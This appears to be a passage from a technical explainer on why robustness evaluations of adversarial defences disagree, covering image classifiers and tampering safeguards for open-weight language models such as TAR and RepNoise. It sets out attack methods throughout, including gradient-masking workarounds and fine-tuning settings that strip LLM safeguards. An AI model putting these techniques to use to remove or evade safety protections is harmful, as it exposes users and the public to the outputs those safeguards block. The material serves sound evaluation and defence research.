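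The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit one.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
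| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A few changed answers are enough to produce the 9.15-point variation on AIME'24, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. The same model varied by only about one point on MATH500. The two DeepSeek models also write long chains of reasoning, which give a small difference more time to grow. FP32 removed nearly all of the variation, but it takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16.

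These were ordinary mathematics tests without an attacker, so the figures don't carry over directly to defences. The TAR evaluation reads the model's preference among four answer letters in a single step, so rounding errors have little chance to build up. But the attack beforehand involves hundreds of training steps, each starting from the rounded result of the last. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the variation in tampering attacks comes from hardware. I would guess that less comes from hardware than from shuffling.

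*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a public jailbreak benchmark on which GPU randomness usually has a negligible effect on results when evaluators run the models on their own machines. Switching some of the models to an outside hosting service changed attack success rates by at most 1 to 3 percent.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on four tests with identical software on three types of GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. Different text can still contain the same final answer, so accuracy may have changed much less. The researchers then wrote routines that add numbers in a fixed order on every GPU. These removed the differences in eleven of the twelve combinations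 of model and test, and in the twelfth only one problem still differed.

Cooper and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so some inputs changed when an evaluation ran past midnight. This made outputs differ on up to 37.6% of problems in comparisons that would otherwise have matched. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware. Anyone who reruns an old evaluation with such a template will have the same problem unless they use the original date.

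Software updates can have similar effects. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a way to verify a model's outputs, notes that the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, determines which numerical routines run. A record of the attack code is therefore incomplete unless it also lists the versions of the libraries the code uses, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and the number format.

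Even a complete record won't help if the model is available only through a company's servers, because the company can change the model without changing its name. On the jailbreak benchmark, one attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the benchmark's creators released their attack prompts, even though the attack and its code hadn't changed. OpenAI had probably patched the models. The leaderboard now records the date of each evaluation and whether the model ran locally or on a hosting service.

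## Why do two versions of the same attack disagree?

Two teams can run an attack of the same name on the same checkpoint, repeat it often enough to rule out chance, and still publish very different scores, because a name such as PGD leaves much of the procedure open. The teams may have written different code, chosen different settings, or used different rules for what counts as a success. Sometimes the code that produced a paper's scores runs a different attack from the one the paper describes.

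### One attack in the paper, another in the code

Defensive distillation, the 2016 defence that RobustML still lists with a 0.45% attack success rate, is an early example. Nicolas Papernot and his co-authors trained one network, used its output probabilities as training labels for a second network of the same size, and kept the second. During training they modified the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

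$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

During training, the logits were divided by a "temperature" $T$ as high as 100, and $T$ was set back to 1 when the network was in use. With $T = 100$, the network learns logits about 100 times larger to make up for the division, so its predictions become extremely confident once the division is removed.

Papernot's team tested the defence with its own attack, now usually called JSMA, which changes an image two pixels at a time. At each step, the attack uses gradients to find the pair that most favours the target class over the others, then sets both pixels fully on or off. If it hasn't succeeded after 112 pixels, about 14% of a handwritten-digit image, it stops.

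As published, JSMA takes its gradients from the logits, but Papernot's team told Carlini and Wagner privately that it had used the softmax probabilities when attacking distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner report this in a footnote to *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) and add that it changes none of their results. In their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they examine both versions, which they call JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities).

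Both versions fail against distillation. JSMA-F fails because its gradient disappears. If the top logit normally exceeds the next by 5, it exceeds it by 500 after distillation, and $e^{-500}$ is about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. JSMA-Z still has usable gradients, but it fails because it gives every class equal weight. It will reject a change that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same change raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. The larger logits after distillation magnify these irrelevant differences.

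The mismatch between the paper and the code therefore didn't affect the conclusion, but it matters to anyone trying to repair the attack. Someone working from the paper has to switch from logits to probabilities and then divide the logits by $T$ to restore the gradient, while the original code needs only the division. Carlini and Wagner made both changes and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network they had trained themselves.

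Which version is stronger depends on the dataset. Both always succeeded on undefended networks with randomly chosen target classes, but JSMA-F changed fewer pixels on MNIST (an average of 45, compared with 56 for JSMA-Z), while JSMA-Z changed fewer on CIFAR-10 (58, compared with 110). So a reader who learns that a paper mixed up the two can't tell whether the mistake raised or lowered the score.

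Papernot and McDaniel also published an update, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), which reports that the defence also works against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. That attack was designed for speed rather than strength, so the result was weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the one-step attack fails, but couldn't explain why it still fails after the division by $T$. Their own attack, which like the fast gradient sign method limits the largest change to any pixel, succeeded on every image they tried.

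### Trainers, losses and overlapping data

Two teams' versions of a tampering attack can differ even more, because the attack includes a whole training run. Qi and colleagues attacked RepNoise twice, first with its authors' training code and then with Hugging Face's SFT Trainer, a widely used library. The second attack was stronger and more consistent, and it left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

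This shows that the second version of the attack worked better, but not why. The main text presents the trainer as the only difference, apart from small details, but the appendix shows that the loss and the way the model produced its answers during scoring also changed. The new code sampled words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, which can turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

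The loss is a plausible cause. Training code processes several texts at once and fills out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. The library skips padding only if the programmer marks it, and the RepNoise code didn't. With $\ell_t$ for the loss on token $t$ and $N$ for the total number of tokens, the attack therefore minimised

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \ell_t + \sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \ell_t + \sum_{t \in \text{padding}} \ell_t\right)$$

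Qi and colleagues kept only the sum over the answer tokens. If a batch has 100 prompt tokens, 100 answer tokens and 200 padding tokens, only a quarter of the tokens in the original average belong to the answers, which the attacker wants the model to learn. Including the other tokens would tend to weaken the attack and make the defence look stronger. The effect could be small, though, because the attack used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels much of a uniform reduction. Nobody has rerun the original code with only the padding error fixed, so its share of the difference is unknown.

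A separate problem with RepNoise's data was that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could move the score in either direction. A defence trained on the test questions may resist them better than new ones, but an attacker who trains the model on them may also get more harmful answers to them.

To check whether the overlap mattered, Qi and colleagues built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no items shared between them or with the defence's training data. The defended model still ended up about as harmful as the undefended one, so their attack doesn't depend on the overlap. But they ran this check with their own trainer, so it doesn't measure how much the overlap changed RepNoise's original scores.

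They also suspect a labelling fault. The dataset includes repeated prompts with conflicting labels for whether an answer is safe, and the original code accepted each label as given instead of taking a majority vote. Some harmless examples may therefore have ended up in the attack data. Nobody has measured this effect either.

The evidence is cleaner for TAR. Here too, the standard library made the attacks more stable and generally more successful, and this time the loss stayed close to the original. Replacing a whole trainer still doesn't identify the lines that mattered, but two comparisons of settings come closer:

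- Two of the TAR authors' own attacks had identical settings except that one updated all the model's weights and the other used LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard. The TAR authors had reported this themselves, and Qi and colleagues reproduced it.
- Another of the original attacks sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues gave it a longer warm-up, the period at the start when the training steps gradually grow to full size, and made the steps shrink again later. The attack then succeeded consistently.

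The LoRA comparison is the stronger evidence because it changed only one thing, whereas the warm-up comparison both lengthened the warm-up and shrank the steps later in training. But the warm-up comparison also tested an explanation. Qi and colleagues had suspected that huge gradients in the first few steps were ruining some attacks, and the early spike in the loss largely disappeared with the new settings. The longer warm-up is the more likely reason, since the steps shrink later in training.

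### The same model under different scoring rules

Two teams can produce identical attacked models or images and still report different scores. For example, the original JSMA attack counts as a failure if it needs to change more than 112 pixels, but Carlini and Wagner counted it as a success however many pixels it changed. By their rule, JSMA-Z succeeded 98% of the time for the hardest target classes on MNIST, but it changed an average of 180 pixels, which is above the original limit. Pixel changes can also be counted in different ways, since changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel can count as one change or three.

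For language models, the wording of the question can affect the score as much as the attack does. TAR's first checkpoint scored about 25% in the official question format and more than 45% in a chat format, which changed both the text around the question and the method of reading the answer.

In the official test, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most likely as the next token, regardless of what it would go on to write. Qi and colleagues kept this method but varied two features of the input: Llama 3's standard chat formatting and a special marker for the start of a text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

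| Chat format | Start marker | No safeguard | TAR version 1 | TAR version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Yes | No | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| No | Yes | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

The start marker alone raised version 1's score by almost 16 points. It is a single token that carries no information about biology, so the model must still have had at least some of the hazardous knowledge. The chat format alone added 6 points, but the two changes together added only about 11, so their combined effect can't be found by adding their separate effects.

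The rest of the rise to 45% came from reading the answers differently. In a chat format, models often begin with a sentence instead of a letter, so the letter scores at the first position don't reliably show which answer they will write. With the start marker in place, adding the chat format lowered the score of the model with no safeguard from 73.2% to 50.2%, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. Qi and colleagues therefore let the models write full answers and had both GPT-4o and people pick out the chosen letter. They counted an answer as wrong if they couldn't find a choice in it.

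When GPT-4o reads the answers, its own knowledge of biology might lead it to report the right letter even if the tested model hadn't given it. That is unlikely here because the human readers also got a figure above 45%.

Version 2 stayed between 24% and 28% in all four formats, which is good evidence that the repair worked on this test. However, its scores for general abilities depended heavily on whether the prompt included the start marker. Qi and colleagues report 24.9% for reasoning and 21.1% for programming without the marker. With it, those scores fall to 0.2% and 0.0%, while those of the model with no safeguard barely change. Qi and colleagues ran each test both ways and used the result more favourable to the model in their main table.

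Questions about harmful behaviour are harder to score because they have no answer key. Somebody, or more often another model, has to judge each answer. Qi and colleagues used three tests, each with its own judge and rule:

| Test | Judge | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | A language model trained for this test | Share of answers judged unsafe |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4, rating each answer from 1 to 5 | Share of answers rated 5 |
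| BeaverTails | A small classifier | Average harmfulness from 0 to 1 |

The original Llama 3 model's rates of 22.2% on SORRY-Bench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI come from different questions, so the gap can't be due to the judges alone. But the scoring rule by itself can make a large difference. Suppose a judge rates ten answers 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If only a 5 counts as a successful attack, the success rate is 20%. If a 4 also counts, it is 40%. If the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their average is 0.45. Chouldechova and colleagues' objection to comparing one-attempt rates with best-of-many rates also applies here, because these three numbers measure different things.

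Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes don't simply cancel out. Let $s$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$\hat{s} = t\,s + f\,(1 - s)$$

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers ($t = 0.9$) and 10% of harmless ones ($f = 0.1$). If the attack succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended model, the measured rate will be 58%. If it succeeds 10% of the time on a defended model, the measured rate will be 18%, which makes the defence look weaker than it is. A judge that misses many harmful answers but rarely flags harmless ones would make both models look safer than they are. The error rates may also differ between the two models, for example if the defence makes a model write garbled text of a kind absent from the judge's training data. Two teams with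 different judges should therefore exchange a sample of answers and have people label them before arguing about the attacks.

### How to recognise a failed attack

The lower of two valid scores is the better bound, but knowing this doesn't explain what went wrong with the weaker attack, and often there is no second attack for comparison. Researchers have therefore developed checks on the attack itself.

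Some failures are programming errors. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found one in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial examples (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). PGD keeps changing the image after it has fooled the model, so a later step can undo the success. The libraries returned the image from the last step, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. Someone who wrote their own PGD and kept the best image could therefore report a lower robust accuracy than a library user with the same model weights and attack settings.

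Their paper lists six kinds of failure, each with an automatic check and a remedy.

| Sign of failure | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | A component has no usable gradient | BPDA |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | The gradient is too noisy to follow | EoT |
| An earlier step fooled the model but the returned image doesn't | The code discards its best result | Return the best image |
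| The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too soon | More or larger steps |
| The image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | The copy leaves out something important | A better copy or a different loss |
| The attack fails even with no perturbation bound | The search is stuck | A different loss |

The checks for gradients and noise need only a few images, so an evaluator can run them before a full attack. The first four remedies are fairly mechanical, but the last two require someone to understand the defence. Pintor and colleagues caution that an attack with none of these signs may still be weak, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs.

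A more direct test is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by replacing a classifier's last layer:

1. Take one test image and make two sets of randomly altered copies. Copies in the inner set stay well inside the perturbation bound, and copies in the outer set lie exactly on it.
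2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to answer 0 for the original image and the inner set, and 1 for the outer set. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate the sets perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.
4. Repeat for many images and record how often the attack changes the answer from 0 to 1.

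Every copy in the outer set differs from the original input by a permitted change that flips the network's answer, so an attack that finds nothing has missed an example that exists. The test leaves most of the defended network unchanged, including any part that might be misleading the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If these often succeed, the planted examples are too easy to find, and a good score is weak evidence that the attack works.

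Defences that also try to detect and reject altered images need two tests. In one, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the other, it must find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass either test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The team found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks, which passed the test.

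A failed test shows that the evaluation is unreliable, not that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding a faulty line in a mathematical proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem without showing that it is false. Passing the test is limited evidence that the evaluation is reliable, because a planted example in a two-class problem may be easier to find than a natural one in the original task.

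The test would have caught the problem with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence. In the corrected attack report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), the outside team ran the original evaluation code on a version of the defence with planted examples. The pass rate was only 60%, so the original attack missed about four in ten planted examples. The 60% can't be used to correct the original score, because natural adversarial examples may be harder or easier to find than planted ones, but it was a good reason to try a stronger attack.

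The team then improved its own attack in stages and published the robust accuracy after each one:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + a plain average in place of CrossMax during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Any of the last four rows could fairly be called "a PGD attack", yet their CIFAR-10 results range from 54.0% to 11.3%. Replacing CrossMax during the search caused the largest drop from a single change, which supports the team's view that CrossMax was masking gradients. The last row combines three changes, so the table doesn't show which of them mattered most.

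### Where to look first

When two scores for the same defence disagree, it is tempting to start by reading the attack code. It is quicker to rule out simpler explanations first, in this order:

1. Same checkpoint. Compare digests of the weights files and check every setting of the defence. The scores without any attack should also match.
2. Same inputs. Use the same images or questions, and compare the exact text that reaches a language model, including the chat format and any start marker.
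3. Same bound. Measure every final image against the original photograph. For a tampering attack, check that the data and the amount of training are within the threat model.
4. Same attack output. Have each team save its altered images or tampered weights, and score one team's files with both teams' scoring code. Any difference must come from the scoring.
5. Same scorer. Choose one scoring method and apply it to both teams' files. Any difference that remains must come from the attacks.

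The third check would have exposed the accumulated-perturbation error in the first attack on Fort's defence. It applies only to the finished images, because an attack can legitimately exceed the perturbation limit during its search as long as the final image obeys it. One of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues used in the corrected report starts with three times the permitted limit and shrinks it as the search goes on.

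The last two checks work best together. Suppose team A reports that its attack makes a defended model answer 10% of harmful requests, and team B reports 55% for what should be the same attack. They exchange tampered models and get these (invented) results:

| | Team A's scorer | Team B's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Model from team A's attack | 10% | 25% |
| Model from team B's attack | 40% | 55% |

Of the 45-point gap, 15 points come from the scoring and 30 from the attacks. Real results may not divide so neatly, as the question formats for TAR showed, but comparing the four numbers will still show whether the scoring or the attacks account for more of the gap.

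The attack code is worth comparing only after that, by changing one part of the weaker version at a time (the gradient, the loss, the data or the number of steps). Sabre's gradient errors would have shown up only at this stage, because they affected only the search. For RepNoise, the obvious first test is to run the original trainer with the padding removed from the loss, because that would isolate the suspected cause.

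## How do authors' scores compare with outsiders' across many defences?

The disputes over Fort's defence, Sabre and TAR became public because an attack had worked, so they can't show how often authors' scores hold up. Studies that test many defences give a better idea. Three of these, by Athalye and colleagues (2018), Tramèr and colleagues (2020), and Croce and Hein (2020), cover image classifiers. Two more cover safeguards for open-weight language models. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same set of tampering attacks on 21 models. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps training.

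| Team | How it chose the defences | What it attacked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | All nine eligible defences from one conference | Its own reimplementations | Six fully broken, one partly, two claims upheld |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Thirteen from three conferences, picked to show different ideas | The authors' code | Accuracy well below the claims for all thirteen |
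| Croce and Hein | Recent conference papers with a model or code available | The authors' models where possible, otherwise retrained ones | Lower scores for 48 of 49 deterministic models and all nine randomised settings |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five defences with released weights, and seven with code the team could rebuild | Released weights and rebuilt models | No defence withstood the full set of attacks |
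| Zloczower and colleagues | Six meant to represent a survey of fifteen | Models built by the team, with the authors' code where available | Harmfulness rose in all 72 attacks on defended models |

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues selected every defence in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks. They left out two with mathematical proofs of robustness and one that claimed to resist only attackers without access to the model. Nine remained, including a method for detecting altered images that its authors hadn't meant as a defence. This selection rule is the strictest of the five because it left the team little room to pick easy targets.

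Only four of the nine defences had complete public source code at the time, and the team attacked its own reimplementations. It first reproduced the authors' scores for at least two defences, which is some evidence that the copies were faithful. The table lists the defences that the new attacks broke and for which the paper gives both the authors' accuracy and the new one.

| Defence | Authors' accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
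|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (rebuild parts of the image) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards what a generative model finds likely) | 46% | 9% |

Seven of the nine relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. The team counts six of these as fully broken, although PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy. The seventh, Defense-GAN, was only partly broken; the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

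Two groups of authors had thought of a stronger attack and dismissed it. The resizing defence's paper called attacking many more random patterns at once "computationally impossible", but EoT was enough to do it. PixelDefend ruled out an attack on the complete system because its gradients vanish and the attack takes a lot of computation, but BPDA gets around both problems.

The two claims that survived both came from adversarial training. The classifier from Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy. The other method was cascade adversarial training. Its authors had run a strong attack on it themselves and reported only 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation bound, and the team measured 15%. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30%, well below the 47% from adversarial training alone, because its authors had trained it against their own weak attack.

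### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that authors evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To test whether this had made the scores reliable, they chose thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if they expected two to fail in the same way, they took only one. They published the results for every defence they selected.

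All thirteen defences scored well below their authors' claims. The accuracy of K-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. A defence called "The Odds are Odd" was supposed to detect 71.4% of altered images and detected none of the team's. Another defence had a claimed accuracy of more than 75% on MNIST when an attacker may change 55 pixels, but the team typically needed to change about 15, the same as for a classifier with no defence.

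One defence, based on error-correcting codes, fell from 57% accuracy under attack to under 5%. It combines several networks, each trained to output one digit of a binary code for the object in the picture. Its implementation passed their outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The team removed some of these steps during the attack and used a different loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. The rest of the drop came from ordinary improvements to the attack: aiming at each wrong class in turn, restarting five times, and keeping any image that fooled the model along the way.

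None of this required new techniques. Authors had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. So a paper's claim to have "evaluated against adaptive attacks" is weak evidence unless the paper also explains how the authors designed those attacks.

The team contacted all the authors before submitting its paper and offered to share its code or altered images. One group didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Bugs in the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although they partly explained the result of the first test of Fort's defence.

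### One fixed attack on 49 classifiers

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same parameters on 49 deterministic classifiers and a modified version on nine settings of randomised defences, without adapting the attack to each defence. They asked authors for models that weren't public, but several didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, so those defences are missing.

All but one of the 49 models scored lower than its authors had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The paper's main results table covers 46 of the 49, and their gaps are distributed as follows:

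| AutoAttack score compared with the reported score | Models |
|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1 |
| Up to 5 points lower | 26 |
| 5 to 10 points lower | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points lower | 5 |
| More than 30 points lower | 6 |

Authors' scores for these 46 models were too high by a median of 3.9 points, and about a quarter were badly wrong. The mean gap is 9.8 points because a few gaps are very large. The largest is on MNIST, where one defence's score fell from 64.25% to zero.

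The bad ones were concentrated among the most impressive claims. These are the five highest claims for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 (second model) | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and others, 2019 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Zhang and Wang, 2019 | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 (first model) | 58.6% | 29.35% |

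The Mądry group's classifier had a reported score of 47.04% and scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, higher than four of these five. Sixteen models on this benchmark had a higher reported score than the Mądry group's, but seven of them scored lower than it under AutoAttack. This is expected when the quality of evaluations varies, because a defence can reach the top of a ranking by being robust or by having faced a weak attack. A reader who chooses a defence by its authors' score is likely to choose one whose score is too high.

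Most of the errors would have been easy to find. One component of AutoAttack, PGD with the new loss, lowered 45 of the 49 scores by itself, while PGD with the usual loss lowered only 21. On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack lowered all nine scores.

AutoAttack lowered every score except that of a classifier by Qin and colleagues. They had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. Qin and colleagues had attacked their model with a variant of PGD that ran for 200 steps from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack uses about 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 gradient-free queries. Authors can therefore match a good outside test if they attack their own defence thoroughly enough, at least when the defence doesn't mask its gradients.

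The scores for randomised defences were worse. They fell in all nine settings, by more than 10 points in seven of them, and the median gap was 22.6 points. However, six of the nine settings come from a single paper, so this isn't strong evidence about randomised defences in general.

### When the standard attack fails too

AutoAttack is a fixed test, so its scores can also be too high, and the gaps above are minimum estimates of the authors' errors. K-Winners-Take-All scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 0.16% under Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack. (The two teams quote slightly different original claims, so they may have tested different checkpoints.)

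The most extreme example is the random ensembles with image-cleaning networks that Boytsov and colleagues built to study this problem. The 90.8% and 18.2% already mentioned belong to one of three such ensembles. The team trained their classifiers with three different perturbation bounds and attacked all the ensembles with a bound of 8/255:

| Bound used to train the classifiers | No attack | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Adaptive attack |
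|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack ranks the three ensembles in reverse order of robustness. The ensemble with the highest score, 90.8%, is the least robust, so anyone using these scores to improve the defence would have made it worse. The gap between the AutoAttack and adaptive attack scores is too large to be sampling error. The team used 500 images, which gives 99% margins of error for the first ensemble of 2.5 points under AutoAttack and 3.6 under the adaptive attack.

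For the simple adaptive attack, the team ignored the cleaning network while searching for altered images that fooled the classifiers, because the network barely changes an image. They then ran those images through the complete defence.

Results for a single model help explain why AutoAttack failed. With one cleaning network and one classifier trained at 2/255, the gradient attacks left accuracy at 92.4%, but Square Attack reduced it to 41.0%. The cleaning network had masked the gradients, which Square Attack doesn't use, so it could partly get around the defence. Choosing among three models at random then made Square Attack ineffective too, probably because it compares the model's scores before and after each change to the input, and the two scores may come from different models.

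Randomness alone didn't make AutoAttack fail. Boytsov and colleagues also tested random ensembles of three different classifiers without cleaning networks, and AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 29%, 42% and 47%, depending on the training bound. These figures are slightly below the individual classifiers' average under PGD, as expected for a stronger attack. AutoAttack can therefore work well on one randomised defence and fail completely on another, and you can't tell which has happened from its score.

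### Safeguards for language models

Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights released by the defences' authors, and sixteen models without added defences. They ran nine kinds of tampering attack, most of them further training on harmful or harmless data, and searched over 40 combinations of settings for each attack and model. StrongREJECT, an automatic scoring tool, rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a fully useful answer. The team excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, by more than a tenth, to avoid counting attacks that merely broke the model.

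Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. The undefended Llama model reached 0.88 and a defence called CRL reached 0.87, so CRL made almost no difference to the worst case, although it did reduce the harm from training on harmless data. TAR had the best result, with a worst case of 0.76. But even before any attack, TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from failing to use the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

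The team also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR and CRL, on three base models using the original papers' default settings. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Four other defences changed the undefended score by at most 0.04 on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison.

The team also tried a weaker attack, with only 64 training steps and 2% harmful training data, and tuned two of the defences against it. With tuned settings, one of them, Booster, lowered harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no setting of either defence kept harmfulness below 0.82. Booster, TAR and some of the other defences were designed for weaker attackers, and their original scores may well have been correct for those attackers. The full-strength results therefore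 limit the range of attacks the defences are useful against, but they don't prove that the first evaluations were faulty.

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They surveyed fifteen defences against harmful training, chose six that covered most of the main approaches, and applied them to four open-weight models. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In total, they ran 72 attacks on defended models and 12 on undefended ones, measuring harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each.

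Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 attacks, with an average rise of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale. The count alone is not decisive, because it includes a rise of only 0.022 and a defence could still be useful if it slowed the attacker down. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most of the 72 attacks, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defence.

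The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model to 0.069 or less at every learning rate. But it lowered the model's starting general-ability score to 0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defence. On Qwen3-8B, the defended model's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, but its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker ended up with a much less capable model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed, so any single result could change in a rerun, though a pattern across 72 attacks is much less likely to be due to chance.

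Both teams tested Booster and another defence, SDD. They built their defended models separately and used different attacks, but both found that neither defence gave Llama 3 models much lasting protection. Their StrongREJECT scores aren't directly comparable because Zloczower and colleagues used their own set of harmful prompts.

Neither team lists the authors' original scores beside its own, so these studies show whether a defence helps but not how far the original claims were from the new results. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, gives a rough comparison. Papers that propose defences against tampering often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but in other teams' tests the best defences have lasted several hundred.

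Defences that try to stop malicious prompts without changing the model's weights have had similar trouble. Zloczower and colleagues note that such defences can look robust against a fixed set of attacks and then fail when the attacker adapts. They cite, among other works, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and others of twelve language-model defences.

### How representative are these results?

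Evaluators usually choose which defences to attack, and they may prefer the ones they expect to break. Suppose 60 of 100 new defences have badly inflated scores, and an experienced attacker can tell which ones from the papers with 80% accuracy. The attacker would pick 48 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. A study of these 56 defences would find badly inflated scores in 86% of them, compared with 60% of all 100.

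Tramèr and colleagues' selection has some of this bias. They chose k-Winners-Take-All because it is designed to mask gradients, and "The Odds are Odd" because they thought it relied on a common misconception. They published every result, which avoided further selection but didn't remove the bias in which defences they chose. That all thirteen failed doesn't mean every defence of that period was weak.

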